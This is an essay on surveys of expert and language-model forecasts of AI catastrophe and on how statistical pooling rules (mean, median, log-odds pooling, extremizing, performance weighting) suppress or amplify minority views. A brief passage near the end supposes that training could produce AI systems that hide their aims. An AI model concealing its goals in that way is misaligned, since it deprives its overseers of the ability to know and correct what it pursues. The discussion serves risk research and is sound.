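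The AI Impacts and LEAP questions cover different events, and neither event includes the other. A permanent AI takeover of the world that killed no one would count for AI Impacts but not for LEAP. A war caused by AI that killed a billion people, after which the survivors rebuilt, would count only for LEAP. So a researcher could give 10% to one question and 2% to the other without contradicting herself. LEAP's question also has a deadline, while AI Impacts' general question has none.

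Some surveys do not ask for probabilities. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews carried out in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. This figure is a share of respondents and cannot be read as a 30% chance of disaster, because a researcher could call an event with a 1% probability very plausible.

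The date of a survey also matters, because opinion can change before the results are published. AI Impacts' answers were about 21 months old on publication. On 5 November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly with the help of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a sharp rise in alarm over the following weeks among people who already worried about AI takeover. All three panels answered before then. The article adds that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that even in this community most people expected the extreme risks to be years rather than months away. A new survey might find higher numbers, but we can't estimate how much higher from the public statements of a few well-known people.

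### How invitations and silence change a minority

A small panel can miss a minority view by chance. If 2% of experts hold a view and an organiser picks 50 experts at random, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of them holds it. With 272 experts, the chance falls to 0.4%.

However, few organisers pick experts at random. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg. They may have influenced one another or noticed the same thing. If the newspaper had written to a different university, it might have received no answers that high, and it would then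 have looked as if Nordic researchers mostly agreed that the risk is small.

Other respondents told the newspaper that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. This is also a minority view, but an average can't include it because it isn't a number. When a survey requires a percentage, people who hold this view have to leave the question blank or give a number they don't believe.

Critics of larger surveys usually object that worried people are more likely to reply. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by writing to every author it can reach at its chosen venues, describing the topic vaguely and paying respondents. Its 2023 invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the last one, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction.

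Most of the people the survey contacts never start it, though. In the 2024 round, 26% of respondents gave at least 25%. If researchers who held that view were twice as likely to reply as others, the 26 in every 100 respondents should be halved to 13 and compared with the other 74, which would make the true share 13 / (13 + 74), or 15%. If they were half as likely to reply, the true share would be 52 / (52 + 74), or 41%.

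The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had barely thought about the subject, since they would have had no special reason to take part. In 2023, AI Impacts looked separately at people who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as for everyone else. This is convincing evidence about the median but weaker evidence about the most worried quarter, because two groups can have the same median and very different extremes. AI Impacts also says that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

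Some people don't respond because they object to the topic. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll that suggested this might explain about 10% of non-responses. The organisation thinks that unlikely, and says the effect would be small anyway. The 2024 figures partly support the claim that the effect would be small. Suppose a tenth of the 90% who did not reply, or 9% of those invited, were objectors who would all have answered close to zero. If everyone else resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 25% would fall only from 26% to about 24%. But the share giving at least 10% would fall from 51% to 46%, which would push the median below 10%. A small bias can therefore change the median noticeably when it lies close to the dividing line between two round-number answers.

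Bias can also work in the other direction. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts gets researchers' addresses.

This shortage could matter because company researchers may hold different views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. These findings are only suggestive, because 25 interviews are too few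 to measure opinion across the wider field.

Adding the missing company researchers would probably not change the survey's totals much. Suppose they make up 5% of the panel but should make up 15%, and that half of them give a probability of at least 25%, compared with a quarter of everyone else. Correcting their share of the panel would raise the proportion giving at least 25% from 26% to 29%. But company researchers may have seen unpublished models and internal test results. If so, the panel is missing that information as well as a few high answers, and readers can't recover it from the percentages.

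Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda said at least 10%. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and safety teams were over-represented. Palisade acknowledges this. The interviews are a good source of reasons for these opinions, but they can't show how common the opinions are inside the companies.

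Public statements have the same limitation. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. About half of AI Impacts' respondents also gave at least 10%, but for a broader outcome with no deadline. Hubinger's estimate looks extreme beside the LEAP median of 0.3% by 2030. Whether his view is a minority one among AI experts depends heavily on which experts are asked and what period the question covers.

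### Panels of language models

Questioning language models costs much less than surveying people, and there is no non-response. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a regularly updated set of forecasts by four of the most capable models. AIRO selects the models using a general index of ability, includes only one per family, and reports the unweighted median of their forecasts. The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

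AIRO's first median for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are more than double those of LEAP's human experts. For 2050, the four models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, the other two models must have averaged 6%, and neither can have answered below 4.5%, so Opus 5 was the outlier. The median would have been the same if Opus 5 had answered 0.001%, while the mean of the four is 5.25%. A reader who sees only the 6% would not know that one model's answer was close to the human experts' median of 2%.

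In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, which gives the institute good reason to take such forecasts seriously. But accuracy on questions that resolve soon does not show that models can reproduce the range of human opinion, and a panel of models does this badly.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' general question to 241 models from 33 developers and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who had answered it in 2023:

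| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which removes some of the variation, whereas each researcher answered once. But his reliability figures suggest that single answers from the models would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so averaging explains little of the difference. If we split the variance as before, disagreement makes up about 2% of the total for the models and 39% for the researchers.

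Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models have learned from much of the same text, probably including published surveys of experts, and their developers train them further in similar ways. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Models released from March 2026 onwards agreed with each other even more closely than older ones did. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

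The models' estimates varied somewhat with price, which is a rough indicator of ability. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. Kauk says more capable models may have more information about what AI can do, but that his results do not show this. Those models may simply have learned the published opinions better.

The comparison with researchers is also flawed because, unlike the researchers, the models saw a list of possible causes. Kauk's instructions asked each model to name the most likely cause of the disaster, and listed four causes with vivid examples in the same message as the question. If models respond to a list of dangers as people do, the list may have raised their estimates. It may also have made their estimates more alike, because it gave every model the same scenarios to consider. The models chose loss of control as the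 cause 88% of the time, whereas the MIT panel's priorities were spread over many risks.

An organiser could try to create more disagreement by telling one model to answer as a sceptical professor and then as a worried safety engineer. The answers would differ, but the organiser's choice of characters would determine how much. Twenty simulated sceptics and one simulated pessimist would make pessimism look rare, however common it is among real experts. Simulated experts may still help test a questionnaire, since an organiser can try a hundred wordings in an afternoon and see which change the answers. They are much less useful for finding a minority view based on private knowledge, because a model cannot have learned something nobody wrote down.

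## What does each way of combining forecasts do to a minority view?

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and eight of them say 1% while two say 50%. Five common rules for combining these forecasts into a single figure give 10.8%, 7.1%, 2.5%, 1% and 0.01%. The rules give these different results even when they all treat the ten experts alike.

### One panel under five rules

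The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights w add up to 1. If they are equal, the result is the ordinary mean, which for the panel is (8 × 1% + 2 × 50%) / 10 = 10.8%. The two dissenters contribute 10 of those 10.8 percentage points.

The panel's median is 1% because its fifth and sixth ranked answers are both 1%. It would still be 1% if the dissenters had said 2% or 99%. Dissenters change the median only when they make up at least half the panel. If five experts said 50%, the median would be 25.5%, and if six did, it would be 50%.

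A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed number of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Dropping one answer from each end of the panel leaves seven answers of 1% and one of 50%, which average 7.1%. If only one expert had dissented, the trimmed mean would have been 1%. Trimming protects the result from a single typing error, but it also discards the answer of a lone dissenter who knew something the others didn't.

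The logarithmic pool, for a yes-or-no event, is the geometric mean of the odds:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then P = O / (1 + O)

It is easier to calculate with logarithms:

1. Convert the probabilities to odds: 1% becomes 1/99, or 0.0101, and 50% becomes 1.
2. Take natural logarithms: −4.595 and 0.
3. Average them: (8 × −4.595 + 2 × 0) / 10 = −3.676.
4. Convert back to odds: e^(−3.676) = 0.0253.
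5. Convert to a probability: 0.0253 / 1.0253 = 2.5%.

The dissenters are a fifth of the panel, so they move the result a fifth of the way from 1% to 50%, measured in log odds. On that scale, 1% is as far from 50% as 99% is.

Extremizing pushes a combined probability further from 50%, because experts hold partly separate evidence. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1, which multiplies the log odds by d. With d = 2.5, the panel's log odds become 2.5 × −3.676 = −9.19, which gives odds of 0.0001 and a probability of about 0.01%. That is a hundredth of the lowest expert's answer. Any d above 1.25 puts this panel's forecast below 1%, and so below all ten experts' answers, even though two of them think a catastrophe is as likely as not.

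### When the sceptics are the minority

The same rules behave differently if eight experts say 50% and two say 1%:

| Rule | Eight at 1%, two at 50% | Eight at 50%, two at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.8% | 40.2% |
| Median | 1% | 50% |
| Trimmed mean (one from each end) | 7.1% | 43.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.5% | 28.5% |
| The same, extremized with d = 2.5 | 0.01% | 9.1% |

The two dissenters move the mean by 9.8 percentage points in both panels, which multiplies the majority's estimate by almost eleven when they are alarmed but cuts it by only a fifth when they are sceptical. With the logarithmic pool, they multiply the majority's odds by 2.5 when alarmed and divide them by 2.5 when sceptical. An organiser who chooses between the mean and the logarithmic pool is therefore also choosing which kind of minority will have more influence on the published percentage.

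A sceptic who answers 0% forces the logarithmic pool to 0%, even if the other nine experts say 99%, because the pool multiplies the experts' odds and 0% means odds of zero. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the pool is undefined. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) avoids the problem by defining the rule only for experts who give every possible outcome a probability above zero. But some of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys answered 0%, so the logarithmic pool of the surveys' raw answers would be zero.

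Analysts usually replace zeros with a small number, but the logarithmic pool depends on which number they choose. Suppose one of the eight experts at 1% changes her answer to one in a million. The logarithmic pool falls from 2.5% to 1.0%. If she says one in a billion, it falls to 0.5%, and each further thousandfold reduction roughly halves it again. The mean is 10.7% with any of these lower answers.

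People who give very small probabilities often can't distinguish one from another, so the logarithmic pool is sensitive to differences that may mean nothing. The linear pool has the opposite fault of nearly ignoring such differences even when they are well founded. An engineer who knows that a company has cancelled a dangerous project might have excellent grounds for saying one in a million instead of 1%, but her lower number would barely change the mean.

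### Combining dates

Experts who forecast when something will happen usually give a range of dates, and organisers can average these forecasts in two ways. They can average probabilities, by calculating the experts' mean probability that the event will have happened by each year. Or they can average quantiles, by calculating the mean date at which the experts' probabilities reach 10%, 20% and so on, separately for each probability level.

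Suppose one expert thinks human-level AI will arrive between 2027 and 2031, and another thinks it will arrive between 2060 and 2080, each spreading probability evenly over the period. Quantile averaging averages the dates at which the two experts reach the same cumulative probability. For a cumulative probability q, those dates are 2027 + 4q and 2060 + 20q, which average to 2043.5 + 12q. The combined forecast therefore runs from 2043.5 to 2055.5, a period to which neither expert gave any probability.

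Averaging the probabilities instead gives two separate periods, with a 50% chance that AI arrives between 2027 and 2031 and a 50% chance that it arrives between 2060 and 2080. Both methods give the same mean date, 2049.5, but they differ on almost everything else:

| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2035 | 50% | 0% |
| Chance by 2045 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Standard deviation | 21 years | 3.5 years |

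Quantile averaging leaves out the variance between experts, so two experts who disagree by four decades appear jointly confident. The logarithmic pool cannot produce a combined forecast in this case, because it multiplies the experts' probabilities for each date and one of those probabilities is always zero.

A minority view can disappear in the same way. If nine experts expect AI between 2060 and 2080 and one expects it between 2027 and 2031, averaging probabilities gives a 10% chance of AI by 2031. Averaging quantiles gives a range from about 2057 to 2075, with no chance by 2031. A reader would see a forecast slightly earlier than the majority's and could not tell that anyone had expected AI within a few years.

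Quantile averaging makes more sense when experts share a view of the problem and differ only by small errors. If one expert gives a range of 2034 to 2038 and another gives 2036 to 2040, the average, 2035 to 2039, is a fair summary of both.

### Why no rule has every desirable property

Statisticians have tried to choose between rules by listing the properties a good rule should have and proving which rules have them. Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the early results in *Combining Probability Distributions*. Two of these properties distinguish the linear pool from the logarithmic pool.

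Marginalization means that the combined probability of an event doesn't depend on how finely the organiser divides the possibilities. Suppose two experts both put the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One gives 9% to deliberate misuse and 1% to loss of control, and the other gives the reverse. If the organiser asks only about the total, both pools give 10%. If she pools the three outcomes (misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe), the linear pool gives 5% to each kind of catastrophe, so the total is still 10%.

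The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, which is √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03 for misuse, 0.03 for loss of control and 0.9 for no catastrophe. These add up to 0.96, so the rule divides each by 0.96 to make the total 1. The total risk becomes 0.06 / 0.96, or 6.25%. Both experts put it at 10%, and the pool is lower only because they disagreed about the cause. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) shows the same effect with two people who agree on the chance of a dry day but disagree about whether any rain will be heavy.

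A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if updating each expert's forecast on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating, provided that all the experts agree about the strength of the evidence. That strength is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. To update by Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies her odds by this ratio.

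Suppose the original panel learns of a laboratory incident that all ten experts consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. If the organiser has already averaged their forecasts to 10.8%, the odds of 0.121 become 1.21, and the probability rises to 54.8%. If the experts update before she averages, the eight in the majority move to 9.2%, the two in the minority move to 90.9%, and the mean is 25.5%. The logarithmic pool gives 20.2% in either order. Dietrich and List point out that when the order affects the result, somebody could change a group's forecast by choosing when to release news.

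Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that the linear pool is at fault here. Experts who thought a catastrophe likely also thought the incident more likely, so they deserve more credit when the incident happens, and an externally Bayesian rule with fixed weights cannot give it to them. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem by Howard Raiffa that pooling and updating give the same result in either order if each expert's weight changes in proportion to the probability that expert gave to the evidence. In the example, the two dissenters' combined weight would rise from 20% to 56%, and the mean of the updated answers would then also be 54.8%.

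When there are more than two possible outcomes, no rule that produces a single set of probabilities can have marginalization, external Bayesianity and respect for unanimity unless it gives one expert all the weight. Around 1980, János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, studied rules under which the combined probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. McConway showed that this requirement is equivalent to marginalization. With more than two outcomes, only linear pools meet it and also keep any opinion that the experts share. But Albert Madansky had shown in 1964 that a linear pool is externally Bayesian in general only if one expert gets all the weight.

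Dietrich and List argue that the choice of rule should depend on what the experts know. They think the linear pool can be a fair procedure, because it represents everyone's opinion, but is hard to justify as a way of finding the truth. If all the experts have seen the same evidence and only interpret it differently, they favour the geometric rule. If each has private evidence, they favour a multiplicative rule, which multiplies the experts' probabilities and adjusts for their shared background knowledge. For instance, if every expert says 90% based on different evidence, the combined probability should be higher than 90%.

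The philosopher Toby Ord used a card game in an online discussion of pooling, and it shows how much can depend on private evidence. Three players each receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and whoever has the king wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say this if she held the king, so the third player must have it, and the right answer is 100%. All five rules would give 50%, including extremizing, because raising even odds to a power leaves them even. No formula that uses only the two numbers can do better, because the answer depends on how the players arrived at them.

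Elkin and Pettigrew describe rules that avoid the theorems by producing a set of probabilities instead of a single number. For the panel, one such rule would give just 1% and 50%. This rule satisfies every requirement on their list and always keeps minority views in the set. But the set would be the same whether nine experts said 1% and one said 50%, or the reverse, so it doesn't show how many experts hold each view.

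### Does log-odds pooling give more accurate forecasts?

The theorems don't settle which method is most accurate, but most tests favour averaging log odds, which gives the geometric mean of odds, over averaging probabilities. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared methods on forecasts from over 1,300 experts on 69 questions about world politics. The extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean beat both the mean and the median.

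*Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) compared several ways of correcting forecasters' typical errors before or after averaging. The best of the simpler methods corrected each person's forecasts, then averaged them in log odds. It improved on the plain mean's Brier score by 26.7% and did better on 86% of the questions. Some of that improvement comes from the correction, so these figures don't measure the effect of averaging in log odds alone.

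On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with equal weight for every forecaster, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Extremizing with an exponent of 2.5 made the Brier score slightly worse, at 0.131, and worsened the logarithmic score from 0.409 to 0.430. An exponent of 1.5 improved the forecasts on recent questions, but anyone who tries several exponents on resolved questions will nearly always find one that would have helped.

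Each pool is mathematically linked to one of the two scoring rules. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 50%, and a reader would otherwise pick one of them at random. Reporting the mean, 25.5%, improves her expected Brier score by 0.06 whether or not the event happens, and no other answer guarantees as large an improvement. Under the logarithmic score, the logarithmic pool, 9.1%, guarantees the largest improvement. Someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% therefore has some reason to prefer the logarithmic pool, since the Brier score almost ignores that difference.

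In a separate 2014 paper, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons why averages tend to be too close to 50%. First, random errors near the ends of the scale mostly push forecasts towards the middle. An expert who believes 1% can easily write 5% by mistake, but she cannot write −3%. Second, sensible forecasters keep their answers closer to 50% because they know they lack some of the evidence. If each of them has a different part of the evidence, the group knows more than any member, so its forecast should be further from 50% than theirs.

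The argument about errors also applies to rare events, and may be stronger there. If the panel's two answers of 50% are careless, the mean is badly wrong and the logarithmic pool is much less so. But if the two experts meant what they wrote, the logarithmic pool discounts a real disagreement as if it were an error. The tests can't show which case is more common in forecasts of catastrophe, because they mostly cover events whose outcomes became known within months or a few years.

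Even when experts hold separate evidence, extremizing can move the forecast of a tail scenario in the wrong direction. Extremizing pushes probabilities away from 50%, which makes sense if people would give an event even odds before seeing any evidence. Suppose instead that two experts both start from a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and each finds separate evidence that raises her estimate to 1%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about ten, so together they multiply the odds by about a hundred, and the combined probability should be about 9%. Extremizing with an exponent of 2 gives 0.01%, because the rule compares each estimate with 50% and so counts both as evidence against catastrophe. Some versions push away from a historical base rate instead of 50%, but a catastrophe that has never happened has no such rate.

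Choosing the exponent is also a problem. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online discussion that draws on Satopää and colleagues' evidence, gives a range of 1.161 to 3.921 for the exponents that worked best in their data. For an ordinary question with a pooled probability of 30%, the two ends of that range give 27% and 3.5%. For the panel of ten, they give 1.4% and about one in 1.8 million. Analysts can narrow the range for ordinary questions by checking past forecasts from the same people, but they can't do that for AI catastrophes.

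Even an extremizing exponent that suits one group can stop working. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so extremizing had less to correct. They could also see one another's forecasts, so their evidence overlapped, which is a reason to use a smaller exponent. The same reason applies to AI experts, who have often read the same papers and taken part in the same exercises.

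The Metaculus forecasts also ran only from 1% to 99%, so the results don't cover cases where one expert says 1% and another says one in a million. Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of unusual events, which favours any rule that produces lower numbers. If experts underestimate the chance of AI catastrophe, producing lower numbers would be a disadvantage. The evidence is good enough to prefer log odds to the mean for a panel that forecasts elections or company results, but not to choose between them for a catastrophe that half the panel puts below 1%.

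### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

The choice of mean became a practical issue in Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at about 1.6%. Other estimates from the same survey answers were several times higher. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, though Open Philanthropy noted that its judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

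Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk and asked them for the probability of each step in a chain based on Joe Carlsmith's. Bates then took the first step's probability from one randomly chosen respondent, the second step's from another, and so on, multiplied them together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have seen no signs of alien civilisations.

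More than half of the simulated chains gave a risk below 3%, because one low answer can make the whole product small. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a further step at 100% leaves that unchanged. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, although a few of the simulated worlds were very dangerous. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds over all the chains, while the arithmetic mean of their risks was 9.65%.

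Mixing answers from different people also lowers the result. Suppose the only two respondents are an optimist who gives each of six steps 10% and a pessimist who gives each 90%. Their totals are one in a million and 53%, which average 27%. If the computer instead picks each step's probability at random from one of them, the mean of all possible chains is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Almost every chain combines the optimist's answers on some steps with the pessimist's on others, a view neither of them holds. A commenter objected that real people's answers are more consistent than these mixed chains, because they come from an overall picture of how AI works.

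Bates had found only modest correlations between the steps, and calculated what the survey would show without the mixing:

| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own chain | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Steps mixed across respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The mixing reduces the mean by a little under half, while switching to the geometric mean reduces the estimate by a factor of six or seven. Most of the gap between a conventional estimate and the headline 1.6% therefore comes from using the geometric mean, not from the survey's findings about AI.

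Bates also replaced answers of 0% with 1% and answers of 100% with 99%, because the method could not use infinite odds. As a result, a respondent who thought a step impossible counted as more worried than one who gave it a 0.1% chance.

In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an employee of the FTX Foundation, speaking personally, argued that bets should be based on the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. In the example, a button pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Across many such buttons, people will win 25% of the time, so the average gain per press is 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20, or $5. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 9%. Someone who used that figure would expect to lose $11 per press and would not press the button.

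Expected losses also depend on the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. If one of two rival models is correct, and one implies a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other 49%, the expected number of deaths is the average over the two models. *Average probabilities, not log odds* similarly favors the arithmetic mean for a reader who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%.

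The commenter still thought the geometric mean was reasonable for combining several experts' estimates of the same step, where it would remove noise between experts. To account for doubt about the world, he thought a forecaster should then consider how uncertain she still is about each step, carry that uncertainty through the whole chain, and take the arithmetic mean of the results.

Bates replied that there was no principled reason to prefer either mean for this survey, and that the whole distribution of risks mattered more. A single number, Bates argued, hides the possibility that we live in either a safe world or a very dangerous one, and it is worth finding out which. The commenter answered that splitting a probability into a distribution adds nothing by itself. A 10% risk can be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and otherwise 0.1%. The difference matters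 only if somebody can discover which risk is the real one, or can do something that works better in one case than in the other. Bates's survey shows how widely opinions vary, but that is not evidence that the possible risks vary as widely.

The best way to combine the panel's ten forecasts therefore depends on why two of the experts say 50%. They might believe, for example, that training will produce AI systems that hide their aims, while the other eight believe it will not. At most one of these models is right, and the mean of 10.8% is then a better guide to the expected loss than the logarithmic pool's 2.5%. If all ten experts agree on how AI works and differ only in how well they turn that into a number, the logarithmic pool or the median is likely to be more accurate.

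Even in the case of rival models, the 10.8% figure depends on equal weights, which imply a 20% chance that the dissenters' model is right simply because two of the ten invited experts believe it. A reader who gives that model a 2% chance would get 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2%, and one who gives it a 50% chance would get 25.5%.

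## Can a method tell when the minority knows more?

When eight experts say 1% and two say 50%, the weighted average can be anything from 1% to 50%, depending on how much weight the two dissenters get. Equal weighting is only a convention, and researchers have looked for something better. Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The surprisingly popular method selects the answer that more people give than the panel expected. Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters to predict what another skilled group will say, which gives them a reason to work hard on questions nobody can check.

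### Weights from questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the late 1980s, and analysts have since applied it to nuclear safety, volcanoes and food-borne disease. Experts answer the questions the organiser cares about, plus about ten seed questions from their own field whose true answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For one seed question in an exercise on food-borne disease, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

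For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Her statistical accuracy is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if her stated probabilities were right. Analysts calculate

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seed questions, s the share of true answers that fell in each range and p the share that should have, and look the result up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten seed questions, some possible scores are:

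| Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

An expert could score well by giving enormous ranges, so the model also measures informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times informativeness. In practice, accuracy affects the weight far more because it varies so much between experts. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) examine in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the best expert's accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

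The model also gives no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff, which the analyst chooses to give the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions. Suppose that in the panel of ten, one of the two dissenters scores 0.83, everyone else scores 0.31, and all are equally informative. Without a cutoff, the two dissenters have 31% of the weight and the combined forecast is 16.4%. With a cutoff of 0.5, only the high scorer has any weight and the forecast is 50%. If the high scorer belongs to the majority instead, the forecast is 9.4% without the cutoff and 1% with it. The difference between these cases may be small, since the table shows that moving one true answer in ten to another range is enough to lower a score from 0.83 to 0.31.

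A single expert sometimes ends up with all the weight. In 14 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the combination that used one set of weights for all questions had exactly the same scores as the best individual expert.

### Does performance weighting beat equal weighting?

The evidence favours performance weighting, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Analysts can rarely check answers to the target questions, so they calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) did this for 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights had the higher combined score in 42 of the studies.

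The advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. Their average accuracy score on the test questions was slightly lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but anyone preparing for a tail scenario may care more about whether the range contains the truth than about how narrow it is.

Cooke and colleagues also compared best guesses. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as those from the median of the equally weighted one. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their whole distributions. Weighting by performance reduced the error by only about another 12%.

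Robert Clemen, an early critic, left out one seed question at a time and predicted it with weights based on the others. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40. Cooke replies that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weighting. For example, one expert might give a coin an 80% chance of heads and another might give it 20%. If the coin lands heads five times and tails five times, the experts deserve equal weight. But if the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the weighted combination gives the omitted tails only a 32% chance. Leaving out one of the heads likewise gives that result only a 32% chance.

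Cooke is right about this bias, and the later tests avoid it by leaving out about a fifth of the questions at a time. He also invented the model and co-wrote the main studies that support it. Even in those studies, performance weighting sometimes fails. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, it did worse than equal weighting no matter how many questions Colson and Cooke used to set the weights.

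There is better evidence that experts differ in skill. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of its scrambled versions. If the experts differed only by luck, we would expect this in two or three studies.

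### Ice sheets and the upper tail

Sea-level rise is a useful comparison for AI because the worst outcomes matter most and nobody will know the answer for decades. In 2013 Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used the classical model to estimate how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level. Colson and Cooke report how different ways of weighting the ten experts performed on that study's 11 seed questions:

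| Weights | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Performance, set for each question | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Performance, the same for all questions | 0.40 | 1.55 |

Cooke's rule of thumb is that doubling the informativeness roughly halves the width of the 90% range. Equal weights would therefore give ranges about twice as wide as the performance weights in the second row. The method in the third row has the same scores as the best single expert, so its range would show one person's view of the worst case.

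De Vries and van de Wal reanalysed the answers to build what they called a consensus distribution. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, point out that this amounts to averaging the experts' quantiles. The same method hides disagreement about dates for human-level AI. In 18 of the 33 studies, quantile averaging was so overconfident that a standard statistical test would reject its ranges.

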